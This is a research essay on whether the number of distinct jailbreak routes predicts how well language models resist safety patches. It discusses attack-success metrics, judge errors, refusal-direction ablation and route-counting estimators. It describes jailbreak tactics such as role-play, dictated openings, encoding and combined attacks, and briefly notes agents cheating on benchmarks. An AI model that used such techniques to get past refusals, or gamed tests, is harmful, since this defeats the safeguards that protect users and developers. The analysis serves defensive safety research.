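# Does the number of distinct exploit routes predict resistance to safety patching?

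## The claim, and the background needed to test it

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Their developers train them to refuse some requests, such as for help breaking into computer systems, and often put filters around them for the same purpose. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. When developers learn of a jailbreak, they usually respond with a patch, which is a change made after release that fixes the known failure by adding filters, retraining the model or editing it.

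The same failure may then happen again in another way. Someone who cannot get forbidden instructions by asking outright may get them through a translation, a piece of fiction or a string of machine-generated characters. Each of these is an exploit route. People often conclude that fixing routes one at a time will not work when there are many of them. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026), a study of AI agents that cheat on tests, comes close to this conclusion when it infers from the diversity and recurrence of the exploits that "single-shot patching is insufficient".

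A commercial release depended on this question in June 2026. Three days after Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5, the US government put export controls on it after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around its safeguards. Anthropic suspended the model for all users. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company suspected that no developer can currently achieve perfect jailbreak resistance, and objected to a recall over one narrow jailbreak. The administration saw the issue as easily resolved, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* (2026). By the end of the month, Anthropic had trained a new filter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the filter blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding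 requests more often. The 99% figure covers only one route, so the filter's effect on the failure as a whole depends on how many other routes exist and whether it blocks those too.

### The claim in testable form

Stated so that evidence could count against it, the claim is this:

> Among safety failures of similar severity, those reachable by more distinct routes keep a higher attack success rate after a targeted fix.

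Attack success rate is roughly the share of forbidden requests on which an attack gets the forbidden behaviour. A targeted fix is one that developers build from the routes they know. The claim predicts that if many failures in one model are fixed with similar care, those with more routes will have higher attack success rates afterward. If the remaining rate is unrelated to the number of routes, the claim is false. The claim is much stronger than the observation that one fix seldom closes every route, which could be true of every failure with two or more routes even if the number of routes didn't predict the remaining success rate.

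Several terms in the claim need defining. *PatchBench* (2026), a collection of verified failures for testing repairs inside models, usefully defines a "safety failure" as a prompt-output pair in which the prompt expresses a clearly harmful intent and the output directly gives help that someone could act on. Vague or merely suggestive answers do not count, because nobody can tell whether a patch has removed anything when the output is borderline.

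"Similar severity" is harder to define because the industry has no agreed scale. Anthropic proposes scoring a jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many distinct tasks it works for, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily someone could find it. Only the first can safely be held constant here. Having many routes makes a failure easier to find and probably easier to use, so matching failures on all four scores would remove part of the difference being tested. "Distinct" is harder still to define, because counting wordings, tactics or internal mechanisms can give very different totals.

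The intuition behind the claim is that blocking one exploit route should help much less when many others remain. Software security has long had a similar argument. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, reports Anderson's argument that many low-probability vulnerabilities favour the attacker, who needs to find only one of them while the defender has to find them all. Errata Security's *Vulns are sparse, code is dense* (2016) restates Bruce Schneier's question of whether vulnerabilities are "sparse", so that each fix improves security, or "dense", so that an unending supply remains after each fix.

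Many exploit routes can depend on the same flaw, in which case one fix can block them all. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a field on a web page and the database runs them. Such an input can be written in a great many ways, but parameterised queries block them all by keeping a user's text apart from the program's commands, so that the database never treats that text as a command. Counting the possible inputs would therefore have been a poor way to predict whether the problem could be fixed. David C (2025), in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, recounts this history to warn that there may be no comparable fix for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a language model reads. Blocking known phrases fails because there are "infinite ways to rephrase an attack",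 and a model has no built-in boundary between instructions and data where a single fix could be applied.

The number of exploit routes is a poor guide to how well a model will resist safety patching until we know whether the routes share an underlying weakness. For language models, finding out requires looking at how they learn to refuse.

### How a chat model learns to refuse

Developers build a chat model in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the model trains on text from pretty much the entire internet, as Quanta Magazine put it in December 2025, and learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. After this stage, the model can continue almost any kind of text, including text its developers don't want it to produce.

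The model is then fine-tuned, which means it is trained further on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples and ratings. Fine-tuning turns the text-predictor into an assistant that follows instructions, and teaches it to decline harmful ones. The assistant still works by predicting tokens, so a refusal is a sequence of tokens that fine-tuning has made likely after a certain kind of request. A jailbreak changes the request, or the settings under which the model runs, so that a different sequence becomes likely.

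Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models*, sort the known jailbreak methods by the attacker's access to the model. White-box attacks need access to the model's internals. They use its gradients (the signals that guide training), read its output probabilities, or retrain it. Black-box attacks only send inputs and read outputs. Some place misleading examples in the prompt, some reword the request, and some use another language model to find a wording that succeeds.

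### Attack success rate and the judge

The usual way to compute the rate starts from a list of forbidden requests, or goals. The tester attacks each goal up to K times, and a judge, which may be a person or a program, labels every response a success or a failure. Then

ASR = (goals with at least one success in K attempts) ÷ (all goals).

The name is slightly misleading. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that the measure is a share of goals, not of attacks, so a tester can raise it just by making more attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) calculates that when p is 1%, ninety attempts give a success rate of about 60%.

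A fair test of the claim has to fix the attacker's effort in advance, because a failure with more routes can look far more resistant to patching only because it was attempted more often. Suppose one failure has three routes and another has thirty, and that after a patch every attempt by any route has an independent 5% chance of success. A tester who tries each route once has about a 14% chance of triggering the first failure at least once, and about a 79% chance of triggering the second. If the tester instead makes thirty attempts at each failure, repeating routes where necessary, the chance is about 79% for both.

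The choice of judge can affect the measured success rate even more than the number of attempts. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three openly available models and scored the responses in several ways. One judge searched for stock refusal phrases and counted a success whenever it found none. Another was a language model instructed to check whether the answer was specific and convincing. For attacks that translate the request into a language with little training data, the phrase-matching judge reported 96.0% success and the language-model judge reported 2.7%. The researchers read 50 final responses from one of the three models and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, without refusing it or giving any help.

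A judge with a respectable overall record can still distort a comparison. Write α for the true success rate, TPR for the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR for the share of failures that it wrongly passes as successes. The rate it reports will on average be

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two equally unsafe systems, each with α at 50%, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. The judge's labels give 60% for one system and 46% for the other. Those figures follow if the judge recognises 90% of successful attacks and counts 30% of failed ones as successes on the first system, against 76% and 16% on the second. A judge's error rates can also differ between exploit routes. Some attacks tend to produce garbled or invented answers, and a judge that counts these as successes will make any safety failure with many such routes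 look resistant to patching.

### Activations, layers and directions

Whether routes meet inside a model depends on what the model computes between reading a request and answering it. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, called a vector, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer adds information from earlier tokens (attention) and the result of a computation on the vector itself. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into probabilities for the next token. The vector for a given token at a given layer is called an activation, and in real models it has thousands of entries. Many researchers think that models represent concepts as directions in the space of activations, so that the activation for a text about cooking lies further along a "cooking" direction than the activation for a text about tax.

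Suppose that activations at some layer have two entries and average (5, 5) over many harmful requests and (2, 1) over many harmless ones. Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one gives (3, 4), the direction in which harmful requests differ from harmless ones. Its length is √(3² + 4²) = 5, and dividing by that gives the unit direction r = (0.6, 0.8). Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) extract candidate directions from real models this way in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*.

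A new request has activation x = (4, 7). We find its component along r, or how far it lies in that direction, by multiplying matching entries and adding: 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 7 = 8. The harmful average has a component of 7 and the harmless average has 2. If the toy model refuses any request with a component above 5, it refuses this one.

Directional ablation removes the component and leaves the rest alone:

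x − 8r = (4, 7) − (4.8, 6.4) = (−0.8, 0.6).

The component is now 0.6 × (−0.8) + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0, so the toy model no longer refuses. The opposite experiment adds the direction. Adding (3, 4) to the harmless average (2, 1) gives (5, 5), with a component of 7, so the toy model refuses a harmless request. In a real model, a direction is a refusal direction if removing it reduces refusal and adding it induces refusal.

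The same picture can show two jailbreaks. One rewording shifts the activation from (4, 7) to (−2, 4), and a different one shifts it to (2, 1). The component is 2 in both cases, so both jailbreaks succeed by lowering the same quantity, which is the corridor in geometric terms. A fix that kept this quantity high would stop both. If refusal depended on two directions, a fix that protected only the first would miss an attack that lowered the component along the second.

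### A bad behaviour and a failed safeguard

Discussions of "routes" tend to conflate ways of reaching a bad behaviour with ways around a safeguard that suppresses it. Anthropic's June releases, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, show the difference. Anthropic explains that they share one underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners. Both models have the skill to exploit software flaws. Finding a hundred jailbreaks for Fable 5 would therefore reveal a hundred gaps in its safeguards, but very little about how the model encodes that skill.

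An agent that cheats on a benchmark does so without anyone having to talk it out of a refusal. The routes here are the different ways it finds to cheat, and they are at least candidates for evidence about a disposition, meaning a tendency that is stable across circumstances. But the repairs in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* change the tests, so they can remove opportunities to cheat without changing the agent's tendency to do so.

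Refusal and safety can be measured separately. Arditi and colleagues give each output one score for whether it contains a refusal and another for whether its content is safe, since a model can fail to refuse and still produce nothing harmful. Nguyen and colleagues gave a model each request a hundred times, unaltered and without a jailbreak, and a language-model judge found at least one unsafe response for half of the requests. Some of the responses were incoherent or off topic, so the exact share is uncertain. They suggest that refusal training is "probabilistic suppression rather than robust exclusion". If they are right, the unsafe behaviour is still present in the model despite its refusals. Most jailbreak research counts ways to get past those refusals.

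### Evidence that bears on the claim

The most direct test would be to collect verified failures in one model, count the routes to each, patch them all by the same method, and then attack the model with held-out methods, which were not used to make the patch. The number of attempts, the judge and the loss of performance in normal use would have to stay the same throughout. Adversarial training, in which developers train a model on attacks found against it, provides part of this test because it can show whether closing the known routes also closes unknown ones.

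Records of ordinary software bugs can help show whether repairs use up the exploit routes. Rescorla looks for signs of this in how often people find security holes in a single release of a program. If the supply of holes is finite and the fixes introduce no new ones, discoveries should become rarer over time.

Experiments on activations test whether different exploits work through a shared internal mechanism. Ablation can show whether refusal depends on one direction or several, and comparing activations under different jailbreaks can show whether prompts with no text in common reduce the same component. Defences that act on activations apply this idea, since a fix to a shared mechanism should also stop attacks that the designers never saw.

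## What makes two exploit routes distinct

To count a failure's exploit routes, researchers need a rule for when two successful attacks use the same route. Under the narrowest rule, the attacks must share their exact wording, so changing a character's name in a story makes a new route. A looser rule is to group attacks by tactic, or template, and count role-play as one route regardless of the characters. Researchers can also group attacks by their cause in training (what in the model's training left the gap) or by internal mechanism (the change inside the model that turns a refusal into an answer).

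### One set of attacks, four totals

Suppose testers find ten prompts that all get the same forbidden answer from a model. The two causes in this example come from a 2023 paper discussed below.

| Successful prompts | Tactic | Cause in training | Internal mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 stories with different characters | Role-play | Competing objectives | Lower refusal component |
| 2 prompts that dictate how the reply begins | Dictated opening | Competing objectives | Lower refusal component |
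| 2 requests in code | Encoding | Mismatched generalisation | Lower refusal component |
| 2 requests in rare languages | Translation | Mismatched generalisation | Lower refusal component |
| 1 request for an unusual output format | Output format | Mismatched generalisation | Lower refusal component |
| **Total: 10** | **5** | **2** | **1** |

The failure can be counted as having ten routes, five, two or one, depending on what makes routes distinct. The count of one assumes that every attack works by reducing the activations' component along the same refusal direction, which experiments might not confirm. If the coded and translated requests succeeded because the model did not represent them as harmful, while the other prompts succeeded even though it did, there would be two mechanisms.

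Whether routes are counted by wording or by tactic can also change which of two failures has more. If a second failure has six successful prompts, each using a different tactic, the first has more routes by wording (ten against six) but the second has more by tactic (six against five). If more routes mean more resistance to patching, the wording count predicts that the first failure will be harder to patch, while the tactic count predicts that the second will be.

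### Wordings and tactics

A count of jailbreak wordings mostly reflects how hard someone looked for them. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested seven commercial models for the research organisation FAR.AI, using attacks assembled from 67 basic techniques that can be combined into more than 100 million valid variants. The team tried 1,000 random variants and 500 that an experienced tester put together by hand. They called a variant universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five subject areas, such as chemical weapons or hacking. On Grok 4.5, 63 of the random variants and 385 of the expert's were universal. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 18 and 231.

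Timm and colleagues doubt that the expert found new kinds of weakness, and conclude that the expert improved attacks on weaknesses that random search had already exposed. Their evidence is that success rates across the ten pairings of those two models with the five subject areas rank in almost the same order under both searches, with a rank correlation of 0.93. This doesn't quite establish their conclusion, because the same models could be weak on the same subjects under both searches even if the expert's attacks exploited different weaknesses. Either way, the total rose from 63 to 385 when an expert replaced random search, so it can't be a property of the model alone.

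Tactics look more stable, but their number depends on who draws up the list. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel et al., 2026), a test from an industry consortium, has eight categories and seventeen finer classes, and assigns each attack to one class by its dominant mechanism. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng et al., 2026) lists five ways of packaging a request, including one for attacks that combine several. A coded request inside a role-play story could therefore count as an encoding attack, a role-play attack or a combination.

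A single named tactic may also contain several routes. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) examines two attack families, each with many possible settings. In both, the best setting failed on some requests where other settings succeeded. A developer who patches against the published setting may therefore leave some requests open to the same attack with slightly different settings.

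### Two causes in training

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) made an early attempt to trace many attacks to a few causes, proposing that safety training fails in two ways.

Some exploits work because of what are called competing objectives. Developers train the same model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and an attacker can write a request that makes these aims conflict. For example, the attacker can tell the model to begin its reply with an agreeable opening. The model has learned to follow instructions that look harmless, and in text like its pretraining data, a refusal is very unlikely to follow such an opening.

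Mismatched generalisation, the other cause, arises because pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. A model may have learned a text encoding from the internet well enough to follow instructions written in it, without ever having trained on an example of refusing such instructions.

Wei and colleagues tested these ideas on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, using 32 harmful requests based on the developers' safety tests. On GPT-4, the dictated opening worked for 22% of the requests. Replacing that agreeable opening with a plain greeting reduced the rate to 6%, as the competing-objectives explanation predicts. An encoding attack worked for 34%, and rules that excluded the usual refusal phrases worked for 25%. All three together worked for 56%, and a larger combination reached 94%.

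Combinations like these draw on both causes, so the causes do not sort attacks into separate groups. The evidence for the two causes is also indirect, because the researchers could not inspect the models' weights or training data. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) refines the two causes by looking at which domains of language each stage of training covered, but still describes the reasons for these failures as "insufficiently understood".

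A more basic difficulty is that most failures would probably score one or two on this scale, and developers cannot use a number that hardly varies to predict which failures will be hard to fix. A failure with a low count is not necessarily easy to repair, either. Wei and colleagues trace competing objectives to the goal that training optimises, and suggest that removing the conflict may require building in human values from pretraining onwards. If they are right, a failure with a single cause could remain after every ordinary patch.

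### A dictionary of attack skills

In *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026) analyze jailbreaks by the skills they use, a level between the single prompt and the broad cause. They hypothesize that new jailbreaks largely recombine skills from earlier ones. One such skill is presenting a harmful request as academic work, which appears in attacks published as different methods.

The team ran an automated pipeline over 32 attack papers from November 2022 to November 2024. According to the project page for *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, this produced 16,901 skills, which the researchers compressed into a dictionary of about 397 primitives. In a sparse dictionary of this kind, each skill s is approximated by a weighted sum of primitives d,

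s ≈ w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₃₉₇d₃₉₇,

in which nearly all the weights w are zero. Two skills that differ only in phrasing should come out as roughly the same mixture of the same few primitives.

The researchers built the dictionary using only attacks from before 15 August 2024, then tested whether it could reconstruct the skills in later ones. Reconstructing a later skill took about five to seven primitives on average. The explanations improved as the researchers added more of the earlier attacks to the dictionary, then levelled off. If each new paper had introduced a new tactic, a dictionary of old ones should have done badly, so this is decent evidence that there are fewer new tactics than new jailbreaks.

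Reconstructing attacks from five of 397 primitives is weaker evidence than it first appears that models can fail in only a limited number of ways. There are about 80 billion ways to choose the five, even before setting their weights, and a vocabulary that flexible might describe many things fairly well. Measuring how well it reconstructs prompts that are not attacks would help check this. Attack researchers also read one another's papers, so part of the repetition may come from their habits.

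The 397 primitives are descriptions in words, so the figure counts tactics. In *Characterizing Model-Native Skills*, which has some of the same authors, Kang, Dabas and colleagues (2026) object to such text-level categories because prompts from different attack families often produce similar activations. The number of internal mechanisms could therefore be much smaller.

Dabas and colleagues then used the dictionary for defence. Their method, Adversarial Skill Compositional Training, trains a model on requests that combine several primitives instead of on a collection of individual attacks, as ordinary adversarial training does. They applied it to two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Zephyr-7B. The trained models gave fewer harmful answers to unseen attacks, including attacks spread over several turns, and still rarely refused harmless requests. Their open model resisted most attack families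 better than OpenAI's o4-mini, and refused harmless requests at a similar rate. They also found that the gains depended on covering more of the primitives, that the amount of training data alone did not explain them, and that resisting elaborate attacks required training on deeper combinations.

The result suggests that many attacks with different names share something that a patch can address. If every new attack were a separate route, training on old skills should have done little against new attacks. The result does not show how such a model fares against someone trying to get around this particular training, since the unseen attacks all came from papers written before the method existed.

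### How often an attack has to work

Even people who agree on a list of tactics have to decide how often an attack must succeed to count as a route. Fang and colleagues provide unusually good data for this because they ran 30 attacks against ten models, using the same harmful requests and the same judge throughout. They reproduced the attacks with a system in which language-model agents turn jailbreak papers into working code.

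The 30 attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.1 at an average rate of 29.5%, but individual rates ranged from 0% (for six attacks) to 94%. Every attack succeeded at least 50% of the time against GPT-3.5-Turbo, a much older model. GPT-OSS-120B, whose weights OpenAI has released, had the lowest average in that comparison, at 9.1%. The table shows how many routes the last two models have under three cutoffs.

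| An attack counts if it works on | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| more than 0% of requests | 30 | 15 |
| at least 20% | 30 | 5 |
| at least 50% | 30 | at least 2 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo has twice as many routes as GPT-OSS-120B at the lowest cutoff, six times as many at 20%, and perhaps fifteen times as many at 50%. The data don't favour any one cutoff. A low cutoff suits someone worried about even a single dangerous answer getting out, while a high one suits someone more worried about a reliable tool for repeated misuse. Researchers testing the claim about patching need to choose the cutoff before they see the results, or they could pick one that makes the claim look true.

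The figure of 30 also counts some variants of the same attack separately, and Fang and colleagues have 26 implementations after merging them. GPT-5.1's worst result, an attack success rate of 94%, and another of 90% come from two variants of one method, which could count as one route or two. Each attack also ran with the settings from its own paper, and some settings allow many more attempts than others, which makes any cutoff easier to reach.

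An exploit route is specific to a model as well as a tactic, so counts do not carry over from one model to another either. Attacks that package the request as code, a database query or a structured document succeeded 65.2% of the time on GPT-5.1 and 2.1% on GPT-OSS-120B.

### Attacks that the model cannot read

An attack may fail because the model refuses it or because the model can't interpret it. Maple and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested eight open-weight models on 264 harmful requests, first in plain form and then disguised, and analysed the results for eleven attacks. The rate of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% for plain requests to 18.65% for disguised ones. Role-play and template attacks had the highest rate, at 35.7%, while encoding tricks and three other categories ranged from 12.0% to 14.9%.

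Maple and colleagues caution that the low rates may reflect a capability threshold rather than a learned refusal of coded requests. A model below the threshold can't decode the request, so it responds harmlessly for reasons unrelated to safety. A model above it can decode the request, and the attack works unless safety training happens to cover that form of disguise. Three of the larger models even gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it. The researchers can't yet say whether these models failed to understand the attacks or detected them, or whether the automated judge failed to understand the replies.

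The judge made many errors on responses that people had labelled, flagging 37.9% of the safe ones as unsafe and missing 16.4% of the unsafe ones. If its error rates had been the same throughout, it would have flagged at least 37.9% of all responses as unsafe, but it flagged only 18.65%. Its error rates must therefore vary considerably with the material, so the figures for each category of attack are best read as a rough ranking.

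In 2023, Wei and colleagues found that an encoding attack worked for 34% of requests on GPT-4 but only 3% on GPT-3.5 Turbo. In 91% of its responses, GPT-3.5 Turbo neither refused nor answered the request, and it could not handle a harmless request in the same encoding. Counting only successful attacks would give GPT-3.5 Turbo one fewer route and make it look safer, when it was just less capable. By the same reasoning, a model can gain routes as it becomes more capable, even if its safety training works as well as before on text it could already read.

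Testers can easily check whether a model understands a disguised attack by sending a harmless request in the same disguise. If the model doesn't understand the request, they can leave the attack out of the count. They have to read the reply to tell a failure to understand from a refusal. Claude v1.3, for example, refused even a harmless request when it was framed as role-play, because of a very blunt safeguard.

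### Closing one route and testing another

The count is meant to predict the effect of patching, so the most useful rule is probably that two routes are distinct if closing one leaves the other open. Testers can apply this rule without deciding whether a coded request inside a story counts as role-play. They choose a success cutoff and a patching method, then patch the model using attack A alone until A falls below the cutoff. If attack B still clears the cutoff on the patched model, B is distinct from A.

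Claude v1.3 offers a rough test of the rule. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role-play. They report that role-play attacks had no success on it, although their detailed results show one working for 9% of requests. Two other role-play attacks worked for 75% and 53% of requests on GPT-4 but for none on Claude. An encoding attack still worked for 38% of requests on Claude, and at least one attack succeeded for each of the 32 requests. On this evidence, the role-play prompts were more or less one route, and encoding was another.

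An attack that asks for encyclopaedia-style text worked for half of the requests on GPT-4 and for none on Claude. The role-play training may have closed that route too, or the route may never have been open on Claude. Only measurements of the same model before and after that training could show which explanation is right.

The rule can give different answers in the two directions, because training against role-play in general will stop a particular pirate story, but blocking the pirate story leaves role-play open. One sensible solution is to count the smallest number of single-attack patches that together close every attack on the list. With ten attacks, this requires ten patched models and ninety cross-tests, and with the 30 attacks in *Jailbreak Foundry* it would require 870 cross-tests for each model.

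Combinations are harder to count. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) proposes that techniques a model resists individually can still succeed in combination. The results for Claude v1.3 are at least compatible with this. The dictated opening never worked alone, the rules against refusal phrases worked for 16% of requests, and the encoding attack worked for 38%, but all three together worked for 66%. If a combination still works after each of its parts has been closed, the rule counts it as an additional route, so there can be more routes than tactics.

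The number of distinct routes also depends on the kind of patch, so a count is incomplete unless it specifies the patch. In the invented example, the failure has ten routes against a filter that blocks exact text, because the filter closes one prompt at a time. It has five against retraining that generalises only within a tactic, and one against a fix to the shared internal step. Something like this happens in practice. Timm and colleagues expected developers to have patched widely circulated jailbreaks word for word, so they adapted the published versions for their tests.

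### The risk of a circular prediction

A count made by this rule can make the claim true by definition. Suppose two failures each have five known attacks that work half the time, and a developer patches each failure against one of its attacks. On the first failure, all five attacks stop working. On the second, only the patched attack stops, and the other four work as well as before. By the rule, the first failure had one route and the second had five. If the claim is true, the second failure should have the higher attack success rate after the fix, and it does. But the second failure was counted as having five routes only because four attacks survived the patch, so the result could not have contradicted the claim.

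Testers can avoid this problem by using separate evidence for the route count and for resistance. They could count routes with a quick trial patch, such as a short round of retraining on one attack, then fix the failure by a different method and measure what remains with attacks that weren't used in the count. The claim could then be false, since a failure might have five routes according to the trial patches and still be completely removed by the real fix. They could also count routes without patching, for instance by comparing activations under different attacks.

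A count of routes based on trial patches measures how badly narrow fixes have generalised for a given failure. If the count predicts the outcome of a broader fix, that may be only because failures that resist small patches also resist large ones. To show that the number of routes itself matters, the count would have to predict better than a simpler measure, such as the average success rate of the other attacks after a single trial patch. The count also covers only the attacks that somebody has already found, so the number still undiscovered has to be estimated separately.

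## How many routes remain, and whether fixing them uses them up

A list of known jailbreaks is only a sample of a model's exploit routes, so a developer who has patched forty routes may not know whether a few remain or thousands. Ecologists face the same problem when they count species in a forest, and their methods for estimating how many they have missed need little more than a record of how often each species was seen.

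### Estimating what nobody has found

Suppose testers collect 200 successful attacks on a model and sort them into 40 kinds, at whatever level of detail they have chosen. Sixteen kinds appeared once, eight appeared twice, and the other sixteen appeared three or more times.

The Good–Turing formula, which I. J. Good developed from an idea of Alan Turing's, estimates the chance that the next success will be of a new kind:

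U ≈ f₁ ÷ n.

Here f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once and n is the number of successful attacks, so U is 16 ÷ 200, or 8%. If the testers removed one attack at random, its kind would be missing from the other 199 only if that attack was the sole example, which is true of 16 attacks in 200. The next successful attack should be of a new kind about as often, so the testers can expect to need twelve or thirteen more successes to find another kind.

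The Chao1 formula estimates how many kinds are still unseen, using f₂, the number seen exactly twice:

f₀ ≈ f₁² ÷ (2 × f₂) = 16² ÷ (2 × 8) = 16.

That would make 56 kinds in all. The formula starts from λ, the average number of times a given kind turns up in a collection of this size. If finds are independent, the chances of seeing that kind zero, one or two times are e^(−λ), λe^(−λ) and ½λ²e^(−λ). When λ is the same for every kind, the expected counts satisfy f₀ = f₁² ÷ 2f₂ exactly. When λ varies, the expected number of unseen kinds is larger, so Chao1 gives a lower bound. λ clearly varies in this example, because the 16 most common kinds account for 168 of the 200 attacks. The testers should therefore expect at least 16 more kinds, most of them rare.

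*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies these methods from ecology to software testing. A fuzzer is a program that feeds another program huge numbers of generated inputs to see what goes wrong. Böhme treats each input as an animal and the behaviour it triggers as its species. He ran the popular fuzzer AFL on six open-source programs for a total of 8.2 months, and found that the estimates had fairly low bias and improved as testing went on. This is encouraging because AFL builds new inputs from old ones that did something interesting, rather than sampling at random.

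However, the estimates cover only what the fuzzer could eventually reach. A team that writes all its jailbreaks in English can estimate how many English routes it has missed, but its data contain no information about attacks in other languages.

Another method compares two searches. Geer (2015), in *The Undiscovered*, explains it with frogs. Catch 41 frogs in a pond, band them and let them go. A week later, catch 62 and find that six have bands. If the second catch is typical, the 41 banded frogs make up about 6/62 of the pond, which gives

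N ≈ 41 × 62 ÷ 6 ≈ 424.

If two teams of testers found 41 and 62 kinds of jailbreak, with six in common, the estimated total would be about 424 (41 × 62 ÷ 6), or 377 after a correction for small samples. Geer suggests trying this method on software by hiring three or more independent teams to attack the same target.

### How attackers break the assumptions

These methods work best when the population stays fixed during the count, the searches are independent, and every kind is about equally easy to find. People who attack language models break all of these assumptions.

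The population of routes changes because developers patch them as reports come in and attackers find ways around the patches. A count that runs for several months may therefore mix attacks on several different models.

Searches are seldom independent either, since attackers read the same papers and copy whatever worked last. Copying makes two teams' finds overlap more, which lowers the estimate. In the frog example, raising the overlap from six to thirty would lower the estimate from 424 to 85, even with the same number of frogs in the pond. If two teams deliberately avoided each other's methods, their finds would overlap less and the estimate would be too high.

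The estimate also tends to be too low when some routes are easier to find than others, because both teams find the easy routes and neither finds the hard ones. Geer passes on a remedy from earlier work on design reviews, which sorts flaws into groups of similar difficulty and makes a separate estimate for each. But difficulty depends partly on which other routes are available, since an attacker has little reason to try a laborious route until a patch closes the easy one.

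The estimates are also very sensitive to how testers sort attacks. In the worked example, suppose a stricter tester splits four of the eight pairs into two kinds each. The number of kinds seen rises only from 40 to 44, but f₁ rises to 24 and f₂ falls to 4, so the Chao1 estimate of unseen kinds jumps from 16 to 72.

Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested how misleading such problems can be. The study uses the overlap between several incomplete logs of AI agents' actions to estimate how many actions all the logs missed. Theodoro knew the true total and could therefore check how often the method's 95% interval contained it. On a live test system, the interval contained the true total in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs because of integrity problems, and if those count as misses, the result no longer clearly meets the study's 90%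 target.

In other tests, which simulated the loss of records, the method failed badly:

| Problem in the logs | How often the 95% interval held the true count | Equivalent for jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Matching records by what the action did, on one set of tasks | 40% | Misjudging whether two attacks are the same kind |
| A fifth more loss for actions that one log could not see | 19% | Routes that every team tends to miss |
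| Losing records in blocks of twelve | 56% | Finding or missing related attacks together |

The method's output showed no sign of these failures. In the live test, removing the log of the system's final state left two logs that tended to lose records at the same time, and the interval then contained the true count in only 10 of the 277 runs. Two teams of testers with the same training and reading list could easily have a similar problem. Theodoro gives six conditions for trusting such a count. People have to check all six by examining how the logs were set up, because a violation cannot be detected from the estimate itself.

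### Are software flaws sparse or dense?

Even an exact count of exploit routes would not show whether patching noticeably reduces their number. Geer, taking up Schneier's question of whether vulnerabilities are sparse or dense, writes that fixing one flaw out of six is a real improvement, while fixing one out of six thousand has no detectable value.

Geer believed that vulnerabilities were "scarce enough" that a plan to corner the world market in them would work. Schneier thought they were plentiful but unevenly distributed, so that eliminating the many easy-to-find ones greatly improves security. Both are quoted in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (Spring, 2023).

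Bug records offer a way to check, because fixing a flaw removes it from the pond. In the version of Geer's method that removes frogs instead of banding them, two hunts of equal effort should catch the same fraction of whatever frogs are there. If the catches are n₁ and n₂, the original population was

N = n₁² ÷ (n₁ − n₂).

Catches of 78 and then 57 imply that there were about 290 frogs at the start. If the second catch is as large as the first, the formula gives no finite estimate, and there are so many frogs that the hunting barely reduces their number.

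Rescorla looked for a decline in the rate of discovery using a US government index of vulnerabilities as it stood in May 2003. In his basic model, each undiscovered flaw has the same chance b of being discovered in any period, so discoveries at time t after release fall off as N × b × e^(−bt), where N is the number of flaws at release. For each of four programs, he counted the flaws found in each quarter after release and fitted a straight line to the counts.

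| Program | Flaws found | Change in discoveries per quarter | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows NT 4.0 | 111 | +0.06 | 0.59 |
| Solaris 2.5.1 | 106 | −0.07 | 0.17 |
| FreeBSD 4.0 | 39 | −0.31 | 0.17 |
| Red Hat Linux 7.0 | 51 | −0.63 | 0.17 |

None of these trends is statistically significant. He also grouped flaws by the year they entered the code, and of the groups from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline. Severe flaws ran out no faster than the rest. When he pooled all the data, which exaggerates depletion, the pool halved in about two and a half years (elsewhere in the paper he gives three and a half). He concluded that the data were consistent with no depletion at all.

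That result is weaker than it sounds, because a few dozen flaws per program are too few to detect anything but a steep decline. In Rescorla's exponential fit for Red Hat, the discovery rate halves in about 20 months, but the standard error is almost as large as the estimate. He also had no measure of how hard people were looking, and the discovery rate could hold steady even as fewer flaws remained if more people were searching.

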